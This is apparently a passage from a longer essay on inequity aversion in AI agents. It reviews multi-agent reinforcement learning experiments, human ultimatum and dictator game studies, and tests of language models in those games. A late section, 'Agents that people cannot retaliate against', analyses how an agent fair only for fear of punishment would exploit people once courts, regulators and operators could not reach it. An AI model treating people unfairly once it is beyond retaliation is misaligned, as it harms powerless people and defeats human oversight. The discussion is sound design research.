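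Agents that maximized only their own points did badly in both games. Groups in which all five agents had the guilt term solved Cleanup. Two of the five regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many more apples. A guilty agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others to eat. Envy did not help in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine the agents that stay in the field, but this does not make cleaning more rewarding.

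In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt. Giving all five agents the guilt term brought only a small improvement. Hughes and colleagues attributed this to a noisy signal, because which agent is ahead depends on the exact arrangement of apples, and that changes quickly. But a single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest last, because it fined the agents that took too much and they learned to take less.

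This experiment is the best evidence that an inequity-averse agent will enforce a norm. The other four agents had no aversion to inequality, but their behavior changed too. A selfish agent could also gain from policing the orchard, since it would share in the apples that survived, but the selfish agents in the experiment never reached a sustainable outcome. The inequity-averse agent had a more immediate reason to fine the others, because each fine reduced another agent's lead over it.

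Enforcement was very wasteful, though. Every successful fine took 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples. The group's apple consumption rose far more than its total score because fines offset so much of the gain. Hughes and colleagues point out that people in laboratory experiments also waste a lot on punishment.

De Jong and Tuyls had tried a milder form of enforcement in a public goods game, where agents choose how many points to put into a shared pot. When a partner had earned more than an agent, the agent punished it with a probability that rose with the difference. Each punishment took 3 points from the partner. A third of the agents always contributed the maximum of 10 points. In populations of 50 to 500 agents, average contributions settled at around 9 points. These agents followed a programmed punishment rule, whereas the envious agent in Harvest learned from its reward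 to punish.

### An early signal of later harm

Overharvesting brings immediate reward, but the harm comes much later, when the apples have run out. A learning algorithm has to connect an action with a consequence that may come hundreds of steps later, after many other events. Researchers call this the problem of temporal credit assignment.

Inequity aversion gives the agent a signal much sooner. An agent that takes more than its share gets ahead of the others, so it incurs the guilt penalty while it is still overharvesting. Envy gives the other agents, which have fallen behind, a reason to fine it at that point.

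Hughes and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying the intrinsic reward, here a penalty, and found that its effect depended on its timing as well as its size. In Cleanup, the delay removed the benefit of guilt. In Harvest, envious agents policed the orchard effectively only when the penalty coincided with the overharvesting.

This is a serious argument against relying on prediction alone. An anticipating agent has to learn that taking too much now will hurt it later, and the selfish agents in these games did not learn this. The intrinsic reward let agents with the same learning algorithm do better without that foresight. But the advantage should shrink as agents get better at predicting distant consequences, and it holds only where being ahead now predicts later harm.

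Hughes and colleagues also explain why guilt works only in some groups. Suppose that in the short term cooperating pays c and defecting pays a larger amount, d. If a fraction q of a large group cooperates, a defector is ahead of the group's average by (d − c)q. With a guilt weight of k on that lead, defecting is worth

d − k(d − c)q

This is less than c only when k × q is greater than 1. With k at 2, more than half of the group must already be cooperating before guilt makes it worthwhile to join them. When everyone else defects, a defector is not ahead of anyone, so it incurs no penalty. In Cleanup, the agents' earliest behavior produces several cooperators, and guilt can then sustain cooperation, but in Harvest the agents learn to overharvest first.

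### Giving when nobody can refuse

Agents in Cleanup and Harvest could always fine each other, so those games can't show how an agent behaves when it can't be punished. To test this, Hughes and colleagues built three small games in which two agents in separate rooms could affect each other only by pressing a button.

In the version closest to a dictator game, all the apples start in the left room. The left agent can press a button that moves every apple it has not yet eaten to the right room. It could therefore share equally by eating half the apples and then pressing the button. The right agent cannot refuse, retaliate or do anything else in return.

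In another version, the left agent starts with twice as many apples as the right agent and can press a button to add apples to the right room without losing anything itself. In the last version, the left agent again starts with twice as many, but the right agent has the button, which destroys any apples the left agent has not yet eaten.

An agent that cares only about its own apples has no reason to press any of these buttons, and the selfish agents behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed significantly more often in both games where pressing helped the other agent, even though in one of them pressing could only reduce their own supply. Envious agents destroyed the richer agent's apples even though they gained none.

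These results support the simplest argument for the design, that the agent's fairness does not depend on being watched or punished. The guilt penalty still applies when a person has no way to refuse, doesn't know that the agent kept more, or will never deal with it again, which matters most for people who have little power to punish the agent.

However, the same reward led envious agents to destroy apples. Designers could avoid this by giving an agent a guilt weight but no envy weight. The agent would share when it was ahead, but as a responder it would accept any offer. It would therefore lose the willingness to enforce norms, which is what made envy useful in Harvest.

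The agents also needed to see everyone's running total, which Hughes and colleagues gave them. Without it, being ahead could not have affected them. An inequity-averse agent has to be able to tell how well people are doing, even though people do not have to watch it to keep it fair.

Hughes and colleagues warned that guilty agents are quite exploitable, and that guilt worked only when most of the group had it. Their agents also responded to rewards already received rather than predicted ones, which can mislead them in games with a lot of chance. Designers also have to choose how many agents in a group should be guilty, envious or selfish, which is harder when the agents' situations differ. Hughes and colleagues expected a hybrid approach to be necessary.

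### Equal but unproductive

An aversion to inequality gives agents no direct reason to produce more. If two agents ruin an orchard at the same rate, their rewards are equal, so neither receives a penalty for guilt or envy.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in two-agent versions of both games. In Harvest, selfish agents depleted the apples but still scored 0.99 out of 1 for equality. Inequity-averse agents also depleted the apples, and together earned 0.43 points per step, slightly less than the selfish agents' 0.49. Wei and colleagues trained each method only once in this game, so this small gap is little evidence of a real difference in earnings.

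Their alternative reward combined the other agent's gains with a preference for equality and used expected future rewards instead of past ones. Agents trained with it earned 0.72 points per step in Harvest. In a harder version of Cleanup, where half of all attempts to clean failed, they earned 0.31, compared with 0.14 for inequity-averse agents. Both agents did substantial cleaning in nine of ten runs, but in only two of ten when they had inequity aversion alone. Wei and colleagues observed that inequity aversion mostly led the agent that wasn't cleaning to leave some apples for the other. This reduced the gap between them but got little more of the river cleaned.

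Strengthening the altruism part of the new reward increased the amount of cleaning, but the most extreme altruism made the division of work and apples very unequal. Strengthening the part that favors equality spread both more evenly without changing the total amount of cleaning. An agent that cares about equality therefore seems to need a separate concern for how much there is to share.

### Recent attempts to repair the design

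*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) rebuilt the original design with a newer learning algorithm and reported less favorable results. In a Harvest game with seven agents and the same fines of 1 and 50, inequity-averse agents averaged a combined score of −1,935. Apples only add points, so fines must have caused the loss. The agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. In the 2018 experiment, one envious agent had been enough to protect the orchard, but here a whole group of inequity-averse agents lost far more points than it gained. The two experiments also used different maps and learning algorithms, so the number of envious agents may not fully explain the difference.

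Mohamed and colleagues found a different problem in Cleanup, where agents with a high guilt weight stopped eating apples altogether. One would expect this from how the fading totals are calculated, since a large enough penalty makes an apple worth less than nothing to the agent that eats it. They also think the running totals misrepresent who is doing well. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that has just cleaned the river, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

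The remedy was to let agents consider the future. Each agent estimated the value of being in another agent's position and added this to that agent's total. The agents also no longer saw each other's rewards. Instead, each learned what its own experiences were worth to it and used this to judge what it saw happening to the others.

With these changes, each of the five agents in Cleanup did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The group produced about 12 percent less than the most productive group in the study, whose agents were rewarded for the others' gains and had no aversion to inequality. But in that group the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The inequity-averse agents were clearly both fair and productive here, though whether an equal division is worth producing 12 percent less depends on what the designers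 want.

The repaired design failed when each agent could see only part of the map. Agents still estimated each other's rewards accurately, but their estimates of each other's future prospects became inaccurate because they relied on an incomplete view. Agents averse to being ahead reacted to leads that did not exist. The look-ahead had corrected the comparison when agents could see the whole map, but now it made the comparison worse. Removing it restored some cooperation, and adding it to agents that could see everyone's true rewards ruined their cooperation too.

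Inequity aversion can also work poorly when agents have unequal opportunities. Demir and colleagues ran Harvest with ten agents, five earning half a point per apple and five earning one and a half. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind, and their envy penalty, which was meant to prevent inequality, grew so large that they stopped moving altogether and left the remaining apples to the high earners.

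Demir and colleagues changed the comparison by placing each agent's running total on a scale from the lowest to the highest value that agent had reached so far. An agent near the top of its own range counts as doing well, even if another earns three times as much per apple. They also let designers give larger social weights to agents with more influence over the environment. With these changes, both kinds of agent cooperated, and the low earners went back to collecting apples.

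Under the new scale, however, equal payoffs are no longer the goal. A low earner counts as doing well when it earns the most it can, even if others earn more, so the scale can hide a disadvantage that many people would consider unfair. It suits cases where the difference in earnings is legitimate or unavoidable, and designers have to decide which cases those are.

Designers also have to choose the weights, and most researchers try many values and keep the ones that work best. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) instead tried to derive a guilt weight from human data. They used an existing experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and regularly rated their happiness. The weight was how much more a participant's happiness dropped after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the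 partner, had made the choice.

This gave a weight of 1.118. Agents trained with it chose the safe payment for their partners 45.9 percent of the time, compared with 48.4 percent for humans, 39.8 percent for agents with a weight of 1, and 10.1 percent for selfish agents. But the standard error of the estimated weight was 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are compatible with no guilt. Mehta and Shah also trained each version only once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference between agents with weights of 1 and 1.118 was due to chance. Their penalty applied when a gamble left the partner with less than the gamble's average payout, even if the agent had done equally badly. The Fehr–Schmidt formula depends on the gap between the two players, so this weight cannot simply replace the guilt weight in it.

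## What each agent does when punishment becomes impossible

An anticipating agent stops sharing once nobody can refuse its offers or punish it, while an inequity-averse agent with a guilt weight above one half keeps sharing equally. An inequity-averse agent with a lower guilt weight may offer half while people can refuse, then nothing once they can't.

### Three agents, with and without rejection

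Three agents each divide $10 in whole dollars and know the invented acceptance curve. Their guilt weights are 0, 0.45 and 0.6, and the agent with a weight of 0 is an anticipating agent. The table gives each agent's expected reward from an offer, after the guilt penalty.

| | Guilt weight 0 | Guilt weight 0.45 | Guilt weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer $3, person can refuse | 5.12 | 3.80 | 3.36 |
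| Offer $4, person can refuse | 5.72 | 4.86 | 4.57 |
| Offer $5, person can refuse | 4.97 | 4.97 | 4.97 |
| Offer nothing, person can't refuse | 10 | 5.50 | 4 |
| Offer $5, person can't refuse | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With rejection possible, the agents offer $4, $5 and $5. Without it, they offer nothing, nothing and $5.

The agent with a guilt weight of 0.45 offers $5 when the person can refuse, like the guiltier agent, but keeps everything when the person can't, like the selfish agent. Raising its offer from $4 to $5 shrinks its lead by two dollars, which reduces its guilt by 90 cents, so the raise lowers its reward from a deal by only 10 cents. The raise also increases the chance of a deal from 95 to 99 percent, which is worth about 20 cents. When the person can't refuse, each dollar the agent gives away still lowers its reward by 10 cents but no longer makes a deal more likely.

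On the invented curve, any guilt weight between about 0.39 and 0.5 has this effect. An agent with the average human weight of 0.33 makes the same offers as the anticipating agent in both games.

An agent whose offers fall from half to nothing when punishment becomes impossible may still have a fairness motive, but one too weak to produce a fair offer without the threat. The recipient gets nothing either way. Designers who want the agent to treat people fairly without that threat therefore have to test how strong its aversion to inequality is in a game where the recipient can't punish.

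The agent's giving falls suddenly because the penalty is a straight line. Under Fehr and Schmidt's curved penalty, with b at 0.42, the agent would offer $4 when people can refuse and still give $2 when they can't.

### What people give when nobody can refuse

In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) had people play either the ultimatum game or the dictator game, some for real money and some for none. With real money, the two games had significantly different outcomes, and doubling the sum did not change this. They concluded that fairness alone can't explain what people offer. But fear of refusal can't explain all of it either, since 79 percent of their dictators in the $10 version gave something and 20 percent gave half, as Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) report in *Dictator game giving*.

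Ultimatum game results did not replicate when the players received no money. Experiments on language models may have the same weakness, since the money in their prompts is imaginary.

Recipients in the dictator game cannot refuse an offer, but dictators may still expect some other consequence. Bolton and colleagues describe an experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and others in which dictators returned their gifts in envelopes, so that the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Two thirds gave nothing, and fewer than 6 percent gave half. Hoffman's team took this as evidence that giving depends heavily on what others might know. Bolton and colleagues tested the idea themselves and found no effect of observation. They thought that differences in the written instructions were a better explanation. An anticipating agent that expects someone to review its decisions could also give money away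 in a dictator game without any fairness motive.

Averages also don't show whether everyone gives somewhat less without the threat or some people stop giving while others continue. Gianotti, Nash and colleagues (2018), in *Neural signatures of different behavioral types in fairness norm compliance*, had 184 people divide 100 units with a stranger, four times under threat of punishment and four times without it. Recipients could spend up to 25 units on punishment, and each unit they spent took 5 from the person who had made the division. Grouping the participants statistically by similar behavior produced three types.

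| Type | Share of participants | Given under threat | Given without threat | Average earnings (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction-based compliers | 57% | 43 | 2 | 22.20 |
| Voluntary compliers | 14% | 45 | 30 | 18.82 |
| Non-compliers | 29% | 21 | 4 | 18.58 |

Most participants behaved much as an anticipating agent would, and they earned the most. They were not necessarily selfish, because the agent with a guilt weight of 0.45 would behave the same way. Even the voluntary compliers gave a third less when nobody could fine them, but this small group still accounted for about three fifths of everything participants gave without that threat.

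The non-compliers were about as selfish as the sanction-based compliers when they could not be fined, but they gave too little when fines were possible. They resemble a self-interested agent that predicts punishment badly or fails to act on its prediction. Gianotti and colleagues recorded brain activity and found some support for the idea that non-compliers fail to act on their predictions. Compared with the non-compliers, the sanction-based compliers had more resting activity in a region linked to self-control, and a stronger brain response during a task that required them to hold back from pressing a button.

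Earlier studies often measured how strategic a person was by subtracting what they gave without the threat of punishment from what they gave under it. Gianotti and colleagues point out that this measure groups very different people together. The difference is about 16 units for the voluntary compliers and 17 for the non-compliers, although the voluntary compliers gave seven times as much as the non-compliers when there was no threat. Anyone testing an artificial agent for a fairness motive should therefore report both amounts.

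Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013), in *Changing social norm compliance with noninvasive brain stimulation*, tested the causal role of the right lateral prefrontal cortex by passing a weak current through the scalp to make the region more or less excitable. Stimulation that increased giving under threat of punishment reduced voluntary giving, and vice versa. Fields (2013) gives the figures in *Neural Circuits of Fair Play Discovered in the Human Brain*, a news account of the experiment. The participants, all women, normally shared 10 to 25 percent without the threat and 40 to 50 percent with it. Under threat, excitatory stimulation raised sharing by 33.5 percent and inhibitory stimulation lowered it by 22.7 percent.

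The stimulation did not change what participants believed the norm required or what punishment they expected. An anticipating agent that calculated perfectly would have made the same offers as before, because its expectations would not have changed. How people adjust their offers under threat of punishment must therefore depend on something besides prediction, plausibly self-control.

Voluntary fairness may not always respond in the opposite way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Altered Voluntary Cooperative Norms Compliance*, stimulated a similar region in 83 students who were contributing to a shared pot, with no punishment possible. Excitatory stimulation raised contributions. Among players who started with 35 game dollars, the average contribution was 27 after excitatory stimulation, 17 after sham stimulation and 11 after inhibitory stimulation.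 Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier work to the balance of power, since everyone in their game had the same choices, whereas a dictator decides alone. The two experiments support the view that people can reach a fair division in more than one way, but they don't establish a brain region for each.

### Language models in both games

Researchers can run the same test on a language model by removing the sentence in its prompt that lets the other player refuse. Polachek and colleagues did this with ten models, five sums of money and two levels of prior wealth. They queried each model 150 times in every condition, for a total of 3,000 queries per model across the two games.

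Only five models offered more when the other player could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) gave more as dictators. GPT-3.5 Turbo also gave more as a dictator at the highest sum, 16 percent compared with 10 percent when the other player could refuse. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the anticipating agent, because it gave almost nothing as a dictator and offered more when the other player could refuse, though still only 4 percent on average.

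Neither design can produce an agent that gives more when the recipient cannot refuse than it offers when the recipient can, so a larger dictator gift would not be a sign of especially strong fairness in either design. Suppose an agent would give $3 if the recipient could not refuse. When the recipient can refuse, an accepted offer of $2 is worth less to the agent than an accepted offer of $3, and the $2 offer is no more likely to be accepted. The agent should therefore offer at least $3, whatever its guilt weight, including zero. This argument assumes only that the chance of acceptance does not fall as offers rise.

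Polachek and colleagues interpret the larger gifts as a sign that the models failed to distinguish the two games. A model may have learned from its training text that people admire generous divisions, and may produce one without calculating the effect of a refusal. Chance and wording could then make the gift larger or smaller than the ultimatum offer.

An equal gift in both games is harder to interpret. The agent with a guilt weight of 0.6 gives half each time because its reward includes a penalty for being ahead. A model that ignores the rule about refusal and associates such games with an even split also gives half in both.

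An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing how much the recipient gets from each dollar given. If every dollar is multiplied by four and the agent gives $2 of its $10, both players end up with $8. An agent with a guilt weight of 0.6 would stop there, whereas a model that gives half out of habit would give $5 and leave the recipient with four times as much as itself. If the recipient instead gets only 25 cents per dollar, each dollar given narrows the agent's lead by $1.25. This reduces the agent's guilt penalty by 75 cents, which is less than the dollar it gives up, so the same agent gives nothing.

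The prompts in Polachek's experiment also complicate the comparison. They came from an earlier study with human participants and include a note that the smallest offer earns the most if the responder cares only about money. An anticipating agent that concluded the responder does care only about money would offer next to nothing in both games. A very low offer when punishment is possible can therefore be a reasonable response to the prompt, even though it would do badly against real people.

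Small changes in wording also had large effects. Every prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. In one version of the ultimatum game, Polachek and colleagues repeated this instruction near the end of the prompt, and seven of the ten models offered more. The repetition changes neither the payoffs nor the responder, so an agent with a stable fairness motive should not have changed its offer. Nor should an anticipating agent, unless it took the repetition as information about the responder.

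*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) studied system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation and that users rarely see. It tested eight models, most of them small and now outdated, on the dictator game with eight different system prompts. It also worded the task in ten neutral ways so that the results would not depend on a single phrasing.

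Most models tended to split the money equally. Short instructions, such as telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, usually made little difference. The much longer system prompts from the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots made several models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, more generous. Gemini also gave away far more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin," although the two are the same. Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split in every condition.

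None of the system prompts contained a threat of punishment, and the recipient was powerless throughout. If changing the instructions can change the gift, whoever writes them partly controls how the model treats people who can't refuse. An inequity-averse agent with a fixed guilt weight doesn't have this weakness if it represents the payoffs correctly. But Einwiller and colleagues did not run the ultimatum game, so their results can't show whether a model that shared equally would have offered more under threat.

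A gift does not reveal the process that produced it, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked inside a small Llama model. They compared its internal states when a prompt described it as generous with those when an otherwise identical prompt described it as selfish. They used the difference to build a direction along which they could push the model's activity while it answered a neutral prompt.

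Without intervention, the model gave 46 percent in the dictator game. Intervening in the generous direction moved its gifts closer to an even split, and intervening in the opposite direction moved them toward zero. The intervention also changed the model's offers in the ultimatum game and the lowest offer it would accept, but it had almost no effect on three arithmetic puzzles.

In this model, giving with and without the threat of punishment depends partly on the same internal features. This overlap is expected of an agent with a general tendency toward fairness, but not of one that shares only after predicting a refusal. However, the researchers found these features by asking the model to play a generous or selfish character, so they may represent the character it is playing, which a different prompt could replace.

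Punishment can also disappear partway through an interaction. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play games of known length, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both do and 1 point each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. A player who refuses to cooperate in an early round risks retaliation, but no one can retaliate after the tenth round.

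Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost always at first and about 57 percent of the time in the last round, when people typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round, whether or not retaliation was possible.

Gemini's record fits an agent that anticipates punishment very well. The Claude models' reasoning still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in the final round. Affonso suggests that they may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not be inclined to reason backward from the end of the game.

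Cooperating in the last round also takes less aversion to inequality than giving in a dictator game, because cooperation creates extra points, while a dictator's gift only moves money from one player to the other. If the other player cooperates, an agent that doesn't will get 5 points and be 5 points ahead. An agent with a guilt weight above 0.4 would prefer the 3 points from mutual cooperation. The agent with a guilt weight of 0.45 would therefore cooperate in the last round if it were sure the other player would too, but it would give nothing as a dictator.

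### Punishment that only partly works

People often lose only some of their power to punish. A customer may be able to cancel an order but not recover a deposit. Güth and Kocher describe a family of games between the ultimatum and dictator games, in which a refusal destroys only part of what the players would have received.

Let k be the fraction of its own share that the agent keeps after a refusal, and assume that the responder gets nothing. At k = 0 this is the ultimatum game. At k = 1 it is what economists call an impunity game, where the responder can turn down the money but can't take anything from the proposer. If people refused as often as on the invented curve, the three agents would make these offers:

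| Fraction the agent keeps after a refusal | Guilt weight 0 | Guilt weight 0.45 | Guilt weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 | $5 | $5 |
| 0.25 | $4 | $5 | $5 |
| 0.5 | $3 | $5 | $5 |
| 0.75 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $5 |

The anticipating agent stops making fair offers once it can keep about 63 percent of its share after a refusal. The agent with the weaker guilt weight offers at least $4 until it can keep about 91 percent. A fairness motive too weak to produce fair offers on its own can therefore make a weak threat of refusal effective.

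A guilt weight also reduces the fine needed to make an agent share equally when nobody can refuse. An anticipating agent shares equally only if the fine is more than a dollar for each dollar its offer falls short of half. With a guilt weight of 0.45, just over 18 cents is enough, and with the human average of 0.33, about 51 cents. Designers who can't be sure of setting the guilt weight high enough therefore have a good reason to combine it with some outside enforcement.

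These calculations assume that people refuse just as often when refusal does less damage. Güth and Kocher report that a weakened right to refuse can still be enough to produce fair outcomes, but that how much a refusal costs the proposer relative to the responder can be crucial.

The impunity game is the extreme case because a refusal costs the proposer nothing, and the evidence on it conflicts. *Dictator game giving* describes an earlier experiment by Bolton and Zwick in which proposers could choose only between an equal split and one that favored themselves. In the last five rounds of the impunity game, every proposer chose the unequal split and every responder accepted it. Only 30 percent of games ended this way when a refusal cost the proposer money.

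*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports that responders refused 30 to 40 percent of unfair offers in an impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the standard ultimatum game. The impunity game rate was similar even when the proposer would never find out. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* also reports that people sometimes refused in private, though less often than in public.

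Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) suspected that some earlier participants had doubted that the proposers were real, because the experimenters had fixed the offers in advance. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, they had real proposers choose between an even split and an 80–20 split, without knowing whether a refusal would cost them anything. Responders, who did know, refused 33 percent of the unfair offers when refusal cost the proposer money and 6.5 percent when it didn't. This is the more convincing comparison, because responders faced the same kind of proposer in both games.

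The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts that nobody will refuse an offer in an impunity game, since turning down $2 leaves the responder $8 behind instead of $6. Private refusals therefore need another explanation, such as anger or self-respect. Refusals have no effect on an anticipating agent, which keeps the same amount either way. An inequity-averse agent can't respond to a private refusal because it doesn't know about it. It will believe that the person has the $2, and so underestimate its own lead.

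Low refusal rates may also hide discontent. Responders in Buskens's experiment accepted far more unfair offers in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, but said they were angrier about them. An agent that learned fairness only from refusals would wrongly conclude that responders were more satisfied in the impunity game, where refusing an offer does not punish the proposer.

Punishment also fails when people can refuse a deal but can't see its terms. In the Yes-No game, which Güth and Kocher also describe, the responder has to accept or reject without knowing the offer, like someone asked to accept a contract they can't read. The responder is then no more likely to reject a bad offer than a good one, so an anticipating agent has no reason to be generous. In the first experiment with this game, people offered less than they do in the ultimatum game but more than they give in the dictator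 game.

### Agents that people cannot retaliate against

A dictator game removes one person's right to refuse in one bargain. An agent that controlled something people could not do without would be in the dictator's position in nearly all its dealings. People would accept whatever it offered because refusing would be worse and they had nobody else to turn to. If courts, regulators and its own operators could not reach it either, nobody could fine it.

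An anticipating agent's behavior follows from the condition for repeated dealings. If retaliation no longer reduces its reward, the agent will treat people unfairly whenever it gains anything by doing so, however patient it is and however long the relationship lasts. Its earlier fair offers would be no evidence of how it would behave afterward, because each would have been the most profitable offer at the time.

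An agent that is fair only to avoid punishment could stay fair for a while if it is unsure whether punishment is still possible. Suppose it would gain $5 by keeping all $10 instead of sharing equally. If it believes there is a 1 percent chance that someone can still punish it, the prospect of losing more than $500 is enough to keep it fair. A severe punishment can therefore deter the agent even when it is unlikely, but only until the agent has good evidence that no one can punish it.

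Some evidence suggests that powerful people don't take everything. *Less power or powerless?* (2008) reports experiments with a modified ultimatum game in which proposers lowered their offers as recipients lost power, but raised them again when recipients had none. Complete powerlessness made proposers see the situation differently and feel responsible for the recipient. Recipients did not foresee this and preferred to have more power.

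This finding suggests that a sense of responsibility, rather than confusion, could explain why the language models gave more as dictators. Polachek's experiment can't show which explanation is right. But people's sense of responsibility gives no reason to expect the same from either design. An anticipating agent has no such motive, and an inequity-averse agent never offers more because the other side has become weaker. Designers would have to add a concern for people who can't defend themselves, or rely on the agent having learned one from human examples. Even then, people who still had a little power might be treated worst, as they were in the experiment.

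A guilt weight above one half protects a single partner who has no power, as the button games of Hughes and colleagues suggested. It protects a large group much less, because the required weight rises with the number of players. An agent facing 99 people would need a guilt weight above 0.99 before it gave away any of its money. An ordinary guilt weight therefore gives the least protection against an agent that deals with a whole population, which is also the agent most likely to be beyond retaliation. Designers could avoid this by adding up the agent's leads over the other people instead of averaging them, but with 99 people even a small weight could then make the agent willing to destroy its own money just to be less far ahead.

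The formula also doesn't account for who originally owned the money. Suppose a person has $10, the agent has nothing, and the agent can take any amount. An anticipating agent that expects no punishment takes all $10, and so does an agent with a guilt weight of 0.45. An agent with a guilt weight of 0.6 takes only $5, because taking more would put it ahead. The equal split is perfectly fair by that agent's standard, even though the person has lost half her money and can do nothing about it.

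## What happens when partners, stakes or games change

Even when people keep their full power to refuse and retaliate, an agent can treat them badly by mistake when they differ from the people it learned from, the sums are larger, or the game is new. An anticipating agent can then wrongly predict when people will refuse. An inequity-averse agent can equalize the payoffs it sees but miss the ones that matter to people.

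### When the agent predicts refusals wrongly

On the invented acceptance curve used so far, half of responders accept $2.50, and a selfish agent dividing $10 in whole dollars offers $4. If people became more tolerant of low offers and half accepted $1.50, the agent's best offer would fall to $3. The agent may or may not judge such a change correctly.

| Amount the agent thinks half accept | Amount half really accept | Offer | Refusals | Agent's average | Person's average |
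|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $2.50 | $4 | 5% | $5.72 | $3.81 |
| $1.50 | $2.50 | $3 | 27% | $5.12 | $2.19 |
| $1.50 | $1.50 | $3 | 5% | $6.67 | $2.86 |
| $2.50 | $1.50 | $4 | 1% | $5.96 | $3.97 |

If an agent wrongly believes in the change, its principal loses 60 cents per bargain. The people it deals with lose $1.62, because they make fewer deals and get less from each one. If the agent is too cautious and misses a real change, its principal loses 71 cents and the people it deals with gain more than a dollar.

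The agent also discovers much sooner that it is offering too little than that it is offering too much. If it expects people to refuse $3 only 5 percent of the time and they refuse 27 percent of the time, the responses to ten offers will typically favor the true refusal curve over the mistaken one by about 15 to 1. If it offers $4 to people who would take $3, they accept nearly every time, as it expected, so it would need almost a hundred offers to get equally strong evidence of its mistake, unless it tried some lower offers.

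The Kenyan farmers and US students show how large such errors could be. An agent that learned from the students would offer the farmers 30 percent. On average, it would earn less than if it offered 40 percent, by more than 20 percent of the sum, and the farmers would get 16 percent instead of 38. An agent that learned from the farmers and offered the students 40 percent would lose only about 5 percent of the sum compared with its best offer.

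A strong guilt weight makes this kind of error harmless in the $10 example, because an agent with a weight of 0.6 offers $5 on either curve. If it wrongly believed in the change, an agent with a weaker weight of 0.45 would cut its offer from $5 to $4, and one with the human average of 0.33 would offer $3, the same as the selfish agent.

With larger sums, it matters whether the curve describes dollars or shares. Suppose an agent learned in $10 bargains that half of people accept $2.50, and now has $100 to divide. If it applies the same curve in dollars, it offers about $5.12, which people who judge an offer by its share of the total would refuse 98 percent of the time. If it applies the curve in shares, it offers about $37, which may be more than it needs to if larger sums make people less willing to refuse, as they did in northeast India. Designers can't tell which version is right from data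 on a single sum, so they would have to train the agent on several.

Araujo and Uhlig found that language models making the offers also choose differently depending on the stakes and on whether the opponent is a person or an AI.

### Whether people refuse a machine as readily as a person

Most acceptance curves come from people bargaining with other people. If an artificial agent relies on one of these curves, its predictions depend on people treating its offers as they would treat a person's.

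*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) tested this with a single round of the ultimatum game over a real dollar. Participants believed the proposer was either another person or a recently developed AI, and all were offered 10 cents. Among the 626 participants whose answers counted, 49.2 percent of those who believed the offer came from an AI accepted it, compared with 37.5 percent of those who believed it came from a person.

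Participants also rated the AI as relying more on reason and less on feeling, and this belief statistically accounted for the difference in acceptance. But they gave these ratings after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* allows for other explanations, including that people hold an AI less morally responsible or don't expect it to follow norms.

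The difference is too small to make very low offers more profitable than an even split. Offering 10 cents to people who accept 49.2 percent of the time earns 44 cents on average, less than the 50 cents from an even split that everyone accepts. If the odds of acceptance rose by the same factor for every offer, the midpoint of the invented curve would move from $2.50 to about $2.26. The best offer would fall from $3.72 to $3.50, but an agent limited to whole dollars would still offer $4.

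Stated norms do not show the same leniency toward machines. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, 2,658 people in the UK and the US rated how socially appropriate various choices were. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so their ratings reflect what they thought other people found appropriate.

In the dictator game, raters judged an even split the most appropriate choice for both people and language models. But they judged eight of the eleven possible splits less appropriate when a model made them on someone's behalf, including every split that favored the dictator. In the ultimatum game, they rated refusing a model's offer as more appropriate than refusing a person's only when the offer gave the responder more than half. For low offers there was no reliable difference. The result for generous offers is probably because giving away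 most of the money is unfair to the person the model represents.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to. For an offer of 10 percent, the norm study found that people consider refusing a machine about as appropriate as refusing a person, while the bargaining experiment found that they refuse machines less often. Unlike someone who only rates a refusal, a responder who refuses gives up her share. She can think a refusal equally justified in both cases and still be less willing to give up the money when the proposer is a machine, perhaps because the offer makes her less angry.

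The two studies also described the machine differently. In the norm study it acted for a person, but in the bargaining experiment participants weren't told that anyone would receive its money. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) found in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* that this difference can matter more than whether the proposer is human. They had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points in a game with up to three stages. A player who refused an offer could make a counteroffer, but each delay reduced what both players could earn. One group bargained with other people, and two groups bargained with GPT-5.4.

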